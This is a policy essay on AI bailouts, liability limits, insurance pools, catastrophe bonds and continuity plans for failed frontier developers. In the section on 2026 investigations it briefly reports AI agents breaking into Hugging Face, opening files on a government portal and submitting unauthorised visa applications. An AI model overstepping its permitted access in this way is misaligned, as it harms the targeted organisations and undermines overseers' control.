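Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how Americans vote after the government spends money on disasters. They matched presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in 3,141 counties. They compared each county with itself across elections, after removing changes that affected the whole country in a given year. They separated relief spending, mostly direct payments to people such as farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness spending, such as flood protection and firefighter training.

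Doubling relief payments before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point on average. Spending on preparedness won the party no votes on average, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

Presidents may send relief to places where they expect it to win votes, which makes it harder to tell how much the relief itself affects votes. Healy and Malhotra themselves cite a study that attributed nearly half of federal disaster relief to politics rather than need. There is also some disagreement about how much voters value preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for it.

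If voters respond to AI incidents in the same way, a president would have a good electoral reason to compensate the victims. The relief in the study went mostly to individuals, so it doesn't show that saving the developer would win votes. The study also suggests that officials in 2027 would win few votes by paying for hospital backup systems or inspectors for developers, even if these prevented far more damage than they cost.

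Voters might well punish a president who rescued the company. Leicht expected a bailout to be a liability for the White House because AI and its developers were so unpopular. The November 2026 midterms pointed the same way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. However, a voter who dislikes AI companies may still want the local hospital's systems working again. Officials could satisfy that voter by restoring the service, and many voters might not notice what happened to the owners.

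### "Others will take its place"

The American government has already faced a small version of the argument over whether any one developer is indispensable. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that she expected a federal "backstop" to help the company finance its data centres. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout?* reports that when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied, "Exactly". She later wrote that the word had "muddied the point" and that she meant government and industry should both play their part in building industrial capacity.

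OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, ruled out any federal bailout. He added that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (Albergotti, 2025, *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*).

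Sacks was answering a question about data-centre finance, but his claim also holds for some incidents. In the five-developer example, if one developer fails, the other four can take over nearly all its work. But a common incident, which stops all five at once, leaves no developer to take over, so having five protects customers only if they are unlikely to fail together.

A developer's competitors might also need time to replace it. Albergotti argues that technology companies are groups of talented people, and that failure usefully scatters them to other firms. Leicht expects other companies to find uses for a failed developer's data centres. Both effects would reduce the long-run loss, but they would do little in the first week for a hospital that relied on the developer, while courts and creditors were still arguing over who controlled the data centres.

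Leicht also doubts that the government could let OpenAI fail and still protect the rest of the industry. OpenAI has signed deals with so many suppliers and customers that its failure would hurt them directly, and investors might lose confidence in every other AI company. One developer's failure could then bring down others whose software had no flaw. Leicht still thinks a bailout is unlikely, partly because much of the money at stake in late 2025 was for data centres not yet built.

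By late 2026 the industry was much larger. A draft resolution by Congressman Greg Casar (2026) values ten or fewer AI-related companies at more than $27 trillion, over 80 per cent of annual national output. Those companies cannot all be frontier developers, and share values are a poor measure of how much customers depend on a company. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) puts AI at about 3.6 per cent of the economy but gives no source.

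The $27 trillion matters more as a measure of how many investors would be unhappy. If one developer's failure reduced the value of these companies by 10 per cent, shareholders would lose $2.7 trillion, more than Anthropic's entire value on its first day of trading. In the earlier calculation, officials would rescue even a developer that failed alone if the political benefit to them exceeded $140 billion. The benefit would reach that level if they valued preventing the $2.7 trillion loss at just over 5 per cent of its size.

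President Trump seems to care a lot about AI companies' share prices. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he sees the industry as an engine of the stock market. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal in November 2026, the chipmaker lost roughly $1 trillion of market value within days. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to take Huang back, which it did eleven days after he resigned.

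Trump intervened quickly and personally in the affairs of a single AI company, Nvidia. The government spent nothing on the company, which was in no danger of bankruptcy, and he may have had reasons besides the share price. But to keep a promise not to rescue a failing developer, the government would have to resist this kind of presidential intervention.

### Investigations and bills in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and opened files on an Australian government portal. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and patch their systems. He rejected the idea that developers are excused when their models act on their own. "If your product does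 that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites.

In July, two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a dangerous model. According to Thubron in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, the events that could lead to an order include ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. A developer that ignored an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. A full year at that maximum would cost $7.3 billion, about 3 per cent of the $237 billion in the earlier example.

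The FRONTIER Act, also introduced in July, would require audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). But as of September, none of the bills in the wider package had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By the end of November, the act's Democratic author was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

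None of these incidents tested a backstop, because nothing suggests that the losses approached what OpenAI or Anthropic could afford. Officials could investigate the companies and threaten them with fines without putting any hospital's systems at risk. In 2029 they would have to weigh punishing the developer against the harm this would do to everyone who relied on it.

Congress could also act much faster in an emergency than the slow progress of the bills suggests, as it did when it rescued the airlines in 2001. More than two dozen House members have joined a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents rapidly and advise Congress on its response. The caucus would draw partly on its members' contacts in the industry, so developers might be among the first to explain what had gone wrong and what they needed.

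A government power to shut down models could also strengthen the case for compensating developers. In 2001, the airlines based their case for aid partly on the government's closure of the airspace. If the Department of Homeland Security ordered a model off the market, the developer and hospitals using it could similarly blame the government for some of their losses. The government could weaken that argument by stating in advance that it would not compensate anyone for an order made necessary by a developer's own carelessness.

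### A twelve-month break from liability

On November 12, 2026, Trump's AI task force discussed relaxing legal liability for cyber incidents, but news reports disagree about who would benefit. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, describes ways to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force wanted regulators to spare companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

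Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on Bloomberg's, presents the liability relief as an incentive for AI companies to report their own serious incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the task force had asked agencies to limit liability for twelve months, perhaps longer. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer go further, claiming the measure protects model developers from damages over incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

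If the relief covers only the businesses that AI agents attack, it does not help the developer in the $1 trillion case. Even if it covers developers, a request to agencies would mainly affect fines and other enforcement. An injured patient's lawsuit can go ahead even if an agency decides not to act. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's claim about damages is therefore hard to reconcile with the other reports. Fines would also be a small part of the bill after a $1 trillion incident.

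The change in tone may matter more than the measure itself. In October the task force warned developers of consequences if they failed to report and fix security incidents. A month later, according to Bloomberg, it was offering incentives instead. Officials had a good reason, since companies that fear punishment may hide what they know. But they softened their position without the pressure of a catastrophe, and the twelve months could easily be extended, as the terrorism programme's three years were.

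### Promises to refuse

Campaigns against AI bailouts come mostly from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders has told AI companies that they won't get a bailout, "period". On October 29 Casar and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, introduced a resolution with 11 other House Democrats urging the government not to rescue insolvent AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff made the same argument in the Wall Street Journal in November and planned his own resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). He did not appear to have introduced it by early December.

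Some Republicans also oppose a bailout, though for different reasons. Sacks argued that competition made a rescue unnecessary, while Casar and Waters object to the public paying for risks taken by the rich. Leicht attributes the White House's denial in 2025 partly to opposition within the Republican Party, and names Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis among Republicans who have positioned themselves against AI.

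Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Casar wants an early vote on the resolution. It could pass the House, but it would only state the House's opinion and would not bind the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, or a later Congress. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a different president may have to decide whether to rescue the developer.

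Casar and Waters mainly had a financial crash in mind, but the draft opposes any measure to rescue an insolvent AI-related firm, whatever the cause. It rejects emergency loans, capital injections and debt guarantees, and calls instead for support for harmed Americans. This position is close to paying the victims and letting the developer fail. The draft also accepts that companies may reorganise through ordinary bankruptcy, which could keep some models running.

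The draft goes too far, however, in opposing special federal assistance to keep an insolvent company's business operating. After a common incident, officials might need to lend a bankrupt developer money for a few weeks so that hospitals could use its models, even if its shareholders got nothing. Refusing could cost the economy $1.5 trillion in the five-developer example, so nobody would believe a promise to refuse. A narrower promise, to wipe out the shareholders and pay for the service only while customers needed it, would be much easier to keep.

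The draft may not go far enough in another respect. It concerns insolvent firms, so Congress could limit a developer's liability before the developer became insolvent and claim to have rescued nobody. The draft would also give holders of pension and retirement funds priority in bankruptcy. If those funds owned the developer's shares, protecting them could mean paying some of its owners.

Congress also has bills that would help the industry indirectly. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the permitting bill a covert bailout, the law professor Cheryl Block's term for help that hides its purpose, such as looser regulation or tax relief. By their account, the bill promises AI companies no public money. "Bailout" is a stretch, since the companies it would help are not yet in distress, but the bill shows how hard it would be to write a ban that covered every favour.

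Some in industry want a public backstop for liability, which is different from what Friar requested. Altman came close to this subject on the day of Friar's remark, when he said on a podcast that he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort" because of AI's economic impact. That reads more like a prediction than a request, and he soon denied wanting a bailout.

Others expect government support whatever politicians promise. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, argues that if leaders believe the race with China is a matter of survival, bailouts are the "natural endpoint" of that belief. Leicht is more sceptical, and thinks Friar's remark made a rescue harder by forcing the White House to rule one out publicly. But Leicht also points out that a developer can benefit without being rescued, because investors will lend to it more readily if they think the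 government might step in.

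## Rules that could make limited coverage last

A rule that limits coverage will survive the $1 trillion incident only if officials still want to follow it afterwards. In the five-developer example, they rescue a developer that fails alone if their political gain exceeds $140 billion, which is the $150 billion cost of the rescue minus the $10 billion of services the rescue preserves. The government can make a rescue less likely by reducing what officials gain from it or by raising its cost. It can also accept that a rescue may happen, but let the owners keep so little afterwards that they stay careful anyway. Some proposals could make a rescue more likely, because money from the industry makes it look cheaper.

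### Paying victims while the owners lose everything

Suppose officials value saving a lone developer at $160 billion, and $60 billion of that comes from pressure by victims who can hope to be paid in full only from the company's future profits. If the state pays the victims itself, the political gain from saving the company falls to $100 billion, and officials let it fail.

The state would take over the victims' claims and pursue the developer in bankruptcy court. If those claims came to $1 trillion and suppliers and landlords were owed $200 billion, the state would hold 83 per cent of the unsecured debt. Under American law, a class of creditors accepts a reorganisation plan only if the holders of two thirds of the voting debt agree, so the state could block any plan. Owners generally cannot keep their shares if a class of creditors rejects the plan and is not paid in full. The state could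 therefore make the owners lose their shares without any new law.

But officials could also use the state's vote to rescue the owners quietly, by accepting a plan that is generous to them or by forgiving the debt. To prevent this, Congress could give the claims to an independent trust and promise the victims a tenth of whatever it recovers. If the developer has $237 billion, the trust would recover about $198 billion, and the victims would get nearly $20 billion on top of their compensation. If a later government forgave the debt, it would be taking money from the victims, who would have grounds to sue.

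Developers' contracts limit how much the state could recover for business customers. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A hospital that paid $2 million in that period and lost $200 million could claim at most $2 million, and so could a state that took over its claim. Injured patients could still sue for more because they never signed the contract. Unless Congress overrode these caps for catastrophic incidents, much of the compensation for businesses would cover losses that the developer's owners would not have borne anyway.

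### Running the models without the old owners

A continuity plan would arrange beforehand for somebody else to run the models if the developer failed.

Suppose losing a developer costs the economy $10 billion a week for the 30 weeks its customers need to switch, or $300 billion in total. A rescue restores service at once and costs the public $100 billion. Under the continuity plan, a new operator takes over at a public cost of $40 billion, which is lower because nobody pays the old company's debts. The plan is better than the rescue if the new operator restores service in less than six weeks. If it would take ten weeks, officials have good reason to rescue the company, and its owners can anticipate that.

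General Motors shows that a large company can change hands this quickly. It filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009, and on July 10 a new company, owned mostly by the American government, took over its main factories and brands. The old shareholders got nothing. But the Treasury had months to prepare, because it had been lending to General Motors since the end of 2008. Car buyers can also wait for a factory to reopen more easily than a hospital can go without its records.

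It would be faster to keep the same staff and computers under a government-appointed administrator while a court cancelled the shares. This would need a new law, since ordinary bankruptcy usually leaves the old managers in charge and can take months to remove the old owners.

The plan also has to keep staff from leaving. Many engineers at AI companies hold company shares, which would become worthless just as rivals tried to hire the engineers away. Paying 2,000 key people $5 million each to stay would add $10 billion to the cost and shorten the time limit from six weeks to five.

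#### Model weights and safety duties

The model's weights might be the most valuable asset the creditors could sell, and the highest bidder might not be the safest. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, warns that a developer's failure could send its staff and technology to less scrupulous companies or foreign competitors. The government has some power to stop a foreign buyer. CSIS reports that the Trump administration has already used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those controls would not stop a careless American buyer, so a continuity plan would need to let a regulator approve the new operator.

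Weights are also easy to copy, so the old company, its cloud supplier and perhaps a bidder that had tested the model could still have them after the sale. The plan would have to state who may keep a copy and require everyone else to delete theirs. Storing an encrypted copy with a custodian in advance would speed up the handover, but it would give thieves another target.

To restore a hospital's service, the new operator would need, besides the model's weights, the software that runs the model, the filters and monitoring that catch misuse, customers' accounts, and enough computers. It would refuse to take over if it had to inherit the $1 trillion debt, so the law would have to free it from old claims while leaving it liable for any new harm.

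Some of the old company's safety commitments could disappear in the sale. American bankruptcy law lets a company abandon many of its contracts, and often lets a buyer take assets free of earlier claims. A contract that gave outside testers early access to new models might lapse as a result. The government should therefore use a statute or licence to require misuse monitoring, incident reporting and fixes for known flaws, because those duties would apply to whoever ran the model.

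If regulators judged the model that caused the incident unsafe, the new operator could offer an older one, provided that hospitals had tested their systems with it. After a common incident, which would disable all five developers, the older model would also have to run on different software to avoid the same flaw. The new operator should then be a company other than those developers, possibly a cloud company.

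### Finding other money first

Insurance, industry pools and bonds can reduce what taxpayers pay. Leung and colleagues argue for judging such schemes by which obstacle to insurance each one removes. For instance, a scheme might raise more money without solving the problem that many losses can occur at once.

#### Mandatory insurance

Under an insurance mandate, each developer pays a yearly premium and its insurer pays claims up to a limit. Suppose all five developers buy $500 million of cover, about the most Trout expects the market to supply, at the 6 to 10 per cent a year that insurers quoted him. Each would pay $30 million to $50 million a year. If one developer caused the $1 trillion incident, its policy would cover 0.05 per cent of the harm. If a single incident triggered all five policies, insurers would owe $2.5 billion, or 10 to 17 years of the five developers' combined premiums.

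The mandate therefore hardly changes the public cost of an incident, and a developer could avoid even the insurer's inspections by insuring itself through a subsidiary. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored this, and describes such a subsidiary as a partition of the company's balance sheet, which adds nothing to the cover available elsewhere.

#### A prepaid pool

In a prepaid pool, developers pay into a fund held outside their companies, and the fund pays once a developer has run out of money. If each of the five developers pays $4 billion a year, the fund has $100 billion after five years, ignoring interest. In the $1 trillion case, the developer pays $237 billion and the fund pays $100 billion, leaving $663 billion uncovered.

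Unlike the nuclear industry's charges after an accident, this money would still be available if every member went bankrupt. But one large incident empties the pool, and the pool would hold only $40 billion if a common incident happened in its second year. Members might also want to stop paying after a few quiet years. Most American banks paid nothing for deposit insurance between 1996 and 2006 because the fund had reached its target.

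A pool could also encourage officials to rescue companies. If they can spend its $100 billion on a rescue and don't count that money as a cost, a $150 billion rescue seems to cost only $50 billion. They would then rescue a lone developer whenever the political gain exceeded $40 billion, rather than $140 billion. The law should therefore reserve the pool for compensating victims and for keeping services running under new owners.

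Even a small pool could help with services. $10 billion would cover about seven weeks of Anthropic's bills at the rate its commitments fall due over the next twelve months, which is long enough for the six-week handover.

#### Shared residual liability

Friedman would make the other developers pay whatever the responsible one could not. The idea comes from state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies cover the claims of a failed insurer. Each developer would pay

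(harm − what the responsible developer can pay) × its risk score ÷ the total risk scores of all the paying developers

Suppose a developer with $237 billion causes $337 billion of harm, leaving a shortfall of $100 billion. If the other four developers have risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they pay $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion respectively, and taxpayers pay nothing.

The developers would also have a reason to watch each other. Suppose each of the other four has $150 billion and would lose all of it if one developer caused the $1 trillion incident. If they persuaded that developer to take care, its yearly chance of an incident would fall from 4 to 1 per cent, saving each of them $4.5 billion a year on average. Together they would save $18 billion, three times the $6 billion that the care costs. None would pay that $6 billion alone, so they would have to reach an agreement.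 Friedman expects developers to negotiate shared safety practices and audits, and suggests exempting these from competition law.

The risk scores might not reward care much, though. Friedman suggests calculating them from compute, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, so they would have the same weakness as a fee based on compute. Friedman also hopes developers will share tools for controlling their models. This would reduce each developer's risk, but if they all relied on the same tool, a flaw in it could cause incidents at many of them at once.

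The charges to cover the $1 trillion incident could bankrupt the other developers. With equal risk scores, each of the other four would owe $191 billion. If each had $150 billion, all four would go bankrupt and $163 billion would remain unpaid. With the whole industry bankrupt, officials would rescue two of the five developers. Limiting the charge to $5 billion a year for each developer would prevent this, but collecting the full $763 billion would take 38 years, and the state would have to advance the money. If a common incident bankrupted all five developers directly, none would be left to pay the charge.

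To limit moral hazard, Friedman would normally make the other developers pay only after the responsible one could pay no more. But he would consider exceptions for a company worth keeping in business, such as one close to a major safety breakthrough. One option is to let an official decide which companies qualify. Every failing developer would then claim to qualify, and the official would have to judge those claims during the emergency, when officials are most likely to be lenient.

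Friedman also suggests that the responsible developer could repay the other developers over time. Suppose it owes $250 billion, pays $100 billion immediately and borrows $150 billion from the fund. If it repays the loan, its owners still lose the full $250 billion. Its rivals would fight any attempt to forgive the loan because they would be owed the money.

#### Catastrophe bonds

Investors put up the money for a catastrophe bond before any catastrophe occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that a developer set up a separate legal entity to hold this money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to fund payouts, and the investors lose the amount released.

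The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would want four to six times that amount on top, so the yearly return would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the proposal, this could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, perhaps helped by a law making the bonds a condition of a developer's licence. But $500 million would pay for less than three days of Anthropic's commitments for the coming year. To cover one $150 billion rescue at the same prices, the developers would have to pay $15 billion to $21 billion a year and find far more investors than the whole catastrophe-bond market has today.

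The bond's money would still be available after an incident that hit several developers at once, because it is held outside the developers, but it would cover only one small payout. Investors would be losing money on AI shares at the same time. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests they could offset those losses by betting against technology shares, but that would add to their costs, and they might want a higher return.

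The event that releases the money affects both how fast victims get paid and how careful developers are. Paying only after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. The bond could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, but it is hard to choose one that reliably indicates a catastrophe. Payment could also depend on the industry's total losses, which avoids arguments about who was responsible but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness across the industry. One compromise is to put the money in escrow after a measurable failure and release it once a court confirms liability.

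Developers with worse scores on an independent safety index would pay investors more, which would reward care. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* also argues that if the bonds did not sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might equally stay away because they did not understand the risk or did not trust the index.

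#### Who has to be liable first

Most of these schemes depend on courts holding developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause. Friedman makes the same point about shared liability, arguing that if courts rarely find the responsible developer liable, the others have little to fear.

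The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would remove much of this liability. Under the bill as introduced, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had only been negligent might then owe nothing, in which case its insurers and rivals would owe nothing either.

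The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, bases strict liability on the claim that frontier AI is an ultra-hazardous activity. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that liability is an inadequate and in some ways harmful means of governing frontier AI, and proposes giving public bodies or neutral experts the power to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. A bond that paid out after a measurable event would not require a liable developer, but it also would not settle whom victims could sue for their remaining losses.

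The table compares the sources of money in the examples above. The pool has been running for five years.

| Source | Pays after one developer causes $1 trillion of harm | Pays after a common incident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $0.5bn | $2.5bn, from five policies |
| Prepaid pool | $100bn | $100bn, for all victims together |
| Shared residual liability | Up to $600bn, bankrupting the other four | Almost nothing |
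| Catastrophe bonds | $0.35bn–$0.5bn | The same amount, once |

### Charging the industry afterwards

Under automatic recoupment, the government pays first, without waiting for a fund to build up, and a law already in force makes the industry repay it. If the government spends $100 billion and collects 2 per cent of an industry's $500 billion yearly revenue, it gets its money back in ten years, provided that enough of the industry survives.

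Like the pool, recoupment can make rescues more tempting. If officials expect to recover 80 per cent of a $150 billion rescue, and care only about what taxpayers lose, the rescue seems to cost $30 billion. They will then save a lone developer if the political gain exceeds $20 billion. Owners who foresee this stop taking care, which makes an incident more likely and raises the yearly cost to society to $187.5 billion, as in the earlier example.

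Congress could avoid much of this by charging the responsible developer's owners first and the rest of the industry only for what remained. It could also limit the charge to the cost of compensating victims. An official who wanted to save the company would then have to find the money elsewhere.

### A ban, and the price of repealing it

A statutory ban on agencies spending money on a rescue would force officials to ask Congress for a new law. This may not delay them much, since Congress passed its aid to the airlines in ten days in 2001. If an outage costs $10 billion a week, a ten-day wait costs about $14 billion, which is small compared with the value of saving a developer that hospitals need. Requiring a two-thirds vote for any rescue would not help much either, because a later Congress could usually repeal that requirement by a simple majority.

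A ban on rescues is harder to repeal if repeal would break a contract. Suppose the government promises each developer $20 billion if it ever rescues one of that developer's rivals. Rescuing a developer that was the only one to fail would then cost another $80 billion, and officials would do it only for a political gain above $220 billion. After an incident that affected several developers at once, they would still save the two whose services were worth $2.5 trillion. This resembles Philippon and Wang's idea of giving the strongest banks a right to support.

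American courts enforce some promises of this kind. In the *Winstar* case of 1996, the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking contracts with savings banks after Congress changed the accounting rules that regulators had promised them. Congress could still change the law, but the government owed damages for the breach. Developers might, however, settle for less than $20 billion each if the rescue came with a liability limit that helped them all.

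The government could also let rescues happen and take most of the benefit from the owners. As a condition of its licence, each developer would agree to issue new shares to the state if it received public money or relief from liability after an incident. Suppose that owners have $500 billion at stake and a rescue is certain to save $400 billion of it. If the state takes a share s of what the rescue saves, care is worth

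3% × [$500bn − (1 − s) × $400bn]

a year to the owners. They pay the $6 billion that care costs if the state takes at least a quarter. For a measure that reduced risk by the same amount but cost $12 billion, the state would have to take three quarters.

The shares would help repay the state, so officials might rescue developers more often. But more frequent rescues would do far less harm if the owners remained careful. Rescuing every developer after every incident would then cost about $45 billion a year, compared with $187.5 billion if the owners expected to keep the $400 billion and took no care.

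A later government could undermine the share rule by giving the shares back to the old owners or selling them back cheaply. Either would be an obvious gift to people the public already blamed, and would be harder to hide than favouring them through a generous defence contract.

### A backstop drafted now and activated later

For its staged federal backstop, CSIS prefers the layers used for nuclear power to the terrorism programme, citing a warning by Trout and colleagues that the latter works as a subsidy and has led to moral hazard. The layers would be:

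| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurance or the developer | About $500m |
| Second | A pool funded by the industry | Low tens of billions |
| Third | The federal government | Not specified |

The figures come from Trout and colleagues' sketch, and CSIS considers them less important than the order of payment. The government should pay only after the industry's money runs out, so that insurers and developers still have something to lose.

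Congress would set the trigger in statute beforehand, specifying the kind of foundation-model failure that counts, the total losses needed to activate federal payments, and the authority that certifies the event. CSIS gives no loss threshold for AI and does not choose an authority.

An insurance dispute over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack shows why the definition of a model failure matters. The attack spread through companies around the world, and insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck, claiming that their policies excluded acts of war. The dispute, over about $1.4 billion, reached an appeals court in 2023 and ended in a settlement in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear it. An AI backstop could face a similar dispute if criminals stole a model that worked as designed and used it to attack power companies, because it would be unclear whether the model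 had "failed".

CSIS does not limit the backstop to a list of developers, and a pool funded by the whole industry suggests universal coverage. But CSIS notes that AI differs from nuclear power, where the reactors are at known sites and one agency supervises them. A single faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses that share no regulator, so CSIS concludes that an AI scheme would need a new way to divide the first losses among developers, their suppliers and their customers. Elsewhere, CSIS describes the backstop as federal reinsurance that would pay the insurers of businesses such as hospitals. A hospital could then collect no matter which developer's model had failed, but only if its own policy covered AI.

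The proposal leaves open whether developers' liability would stop at the second layer. If it didn't, the developer in the $1 trillion case would still lose its $237 billion, and with a $30 billion pool the government would pay about $733 billion. If liability stopped there, as it does for nuclear power, the government would pay almost $970 billion. A developer would then lose at most $6.5 billion, made up of its own $500 million and a fifth of the pool. Precautions that cut its risk by 3 percentage points would be worth less than $200 million a year to the owners, compared with $15 billion if they could lose everything.

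CSIS proposes that, before activating the backstop, the government collect data on AI incidents and map which losses private insurance excludes. The incident database would follow a system that NASA runs for aviation, which removes names from reports and gives the people who file them some protection from punishment. Reporting would be mandatory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. The data would help insurers price ordinary mistakes, but thousands of reports about wrong invoices would be little help in estimating how often a model might cause a trillion dollars of damage.

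More practically, the delay means that if an incident happened before the backstop was active, Congress would have a finished bill to pass in the first week, including a clause wiping out the owners' stakes. Congress had no such draft when it wrote the airlines' aid package. But lenders might also treat the draft as a promise and stop charging careless developers more. CSIS overlooks this effect when it argues that a backstop that never triggers costs nothing.

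### Universal and limited versions

A government does not have to apply every device to the same developers.

| Device | If it applies to every developer | If it applies only to listed developers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment to victims | Everyone harmed gets paid | Victims of unlisted developers push for a rescue |
| Continuity plan | Higher standing cost, but no critical service left out | Cheaper, but fails if hospitals move to an unlisted developer |
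| Prepaid pool | $100bn after five years from five developers | $40bn after five years from two |
| Recoupment | Careful developers help pay for careless ones | Unlisted developers may benefit without paying |
| Ban on rescues | Reassures nobody if a critical service has no other operator | Weakest for an unlisted developer that has become critical |
| Shares for the state | Owners lose heavily in any rescue | Unlisted owners keep more if officials save them |

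Limited coverage seems easiest to sustain if the government limits only its promise to keep services running, not compensation for victims, because a patient harmed by an unlisted developer's model needs compensation as much as anyone else. The share rule also has to cover unlisted developers, since rescuing one would break the government's commitment to limit coverage.

Continuity plans cost more to extend. Suppose keeping a plan ready, including spare computers and regular drills, costs $1 billion a year per developer. Covering all five developers instead of only the two on the list would then add $3 billion a year. If an unlisted developer became critical and had no plan, its owners would expect a rescue and stop taking care, at a net cost to society of $24 billion a year. If the extra plans would prevent this, they are worth having when the chance of it happening without them is more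 than one in eight.

Congress could take its definition of who should prepare a plan from the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill described by CSIS. The bill would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier within a year and undergo checks every six months. The same verifiers could test whether another operator could run the developer's models. CSIS strongly supports such verifiers, but Fathom, the group that developed the idea, paid for CSIS's research. The revenue threshold would miss a small developer whose model had become essential to a few hospitals, so regulators would also need to ask critical services which models they could not replace within six weeks.
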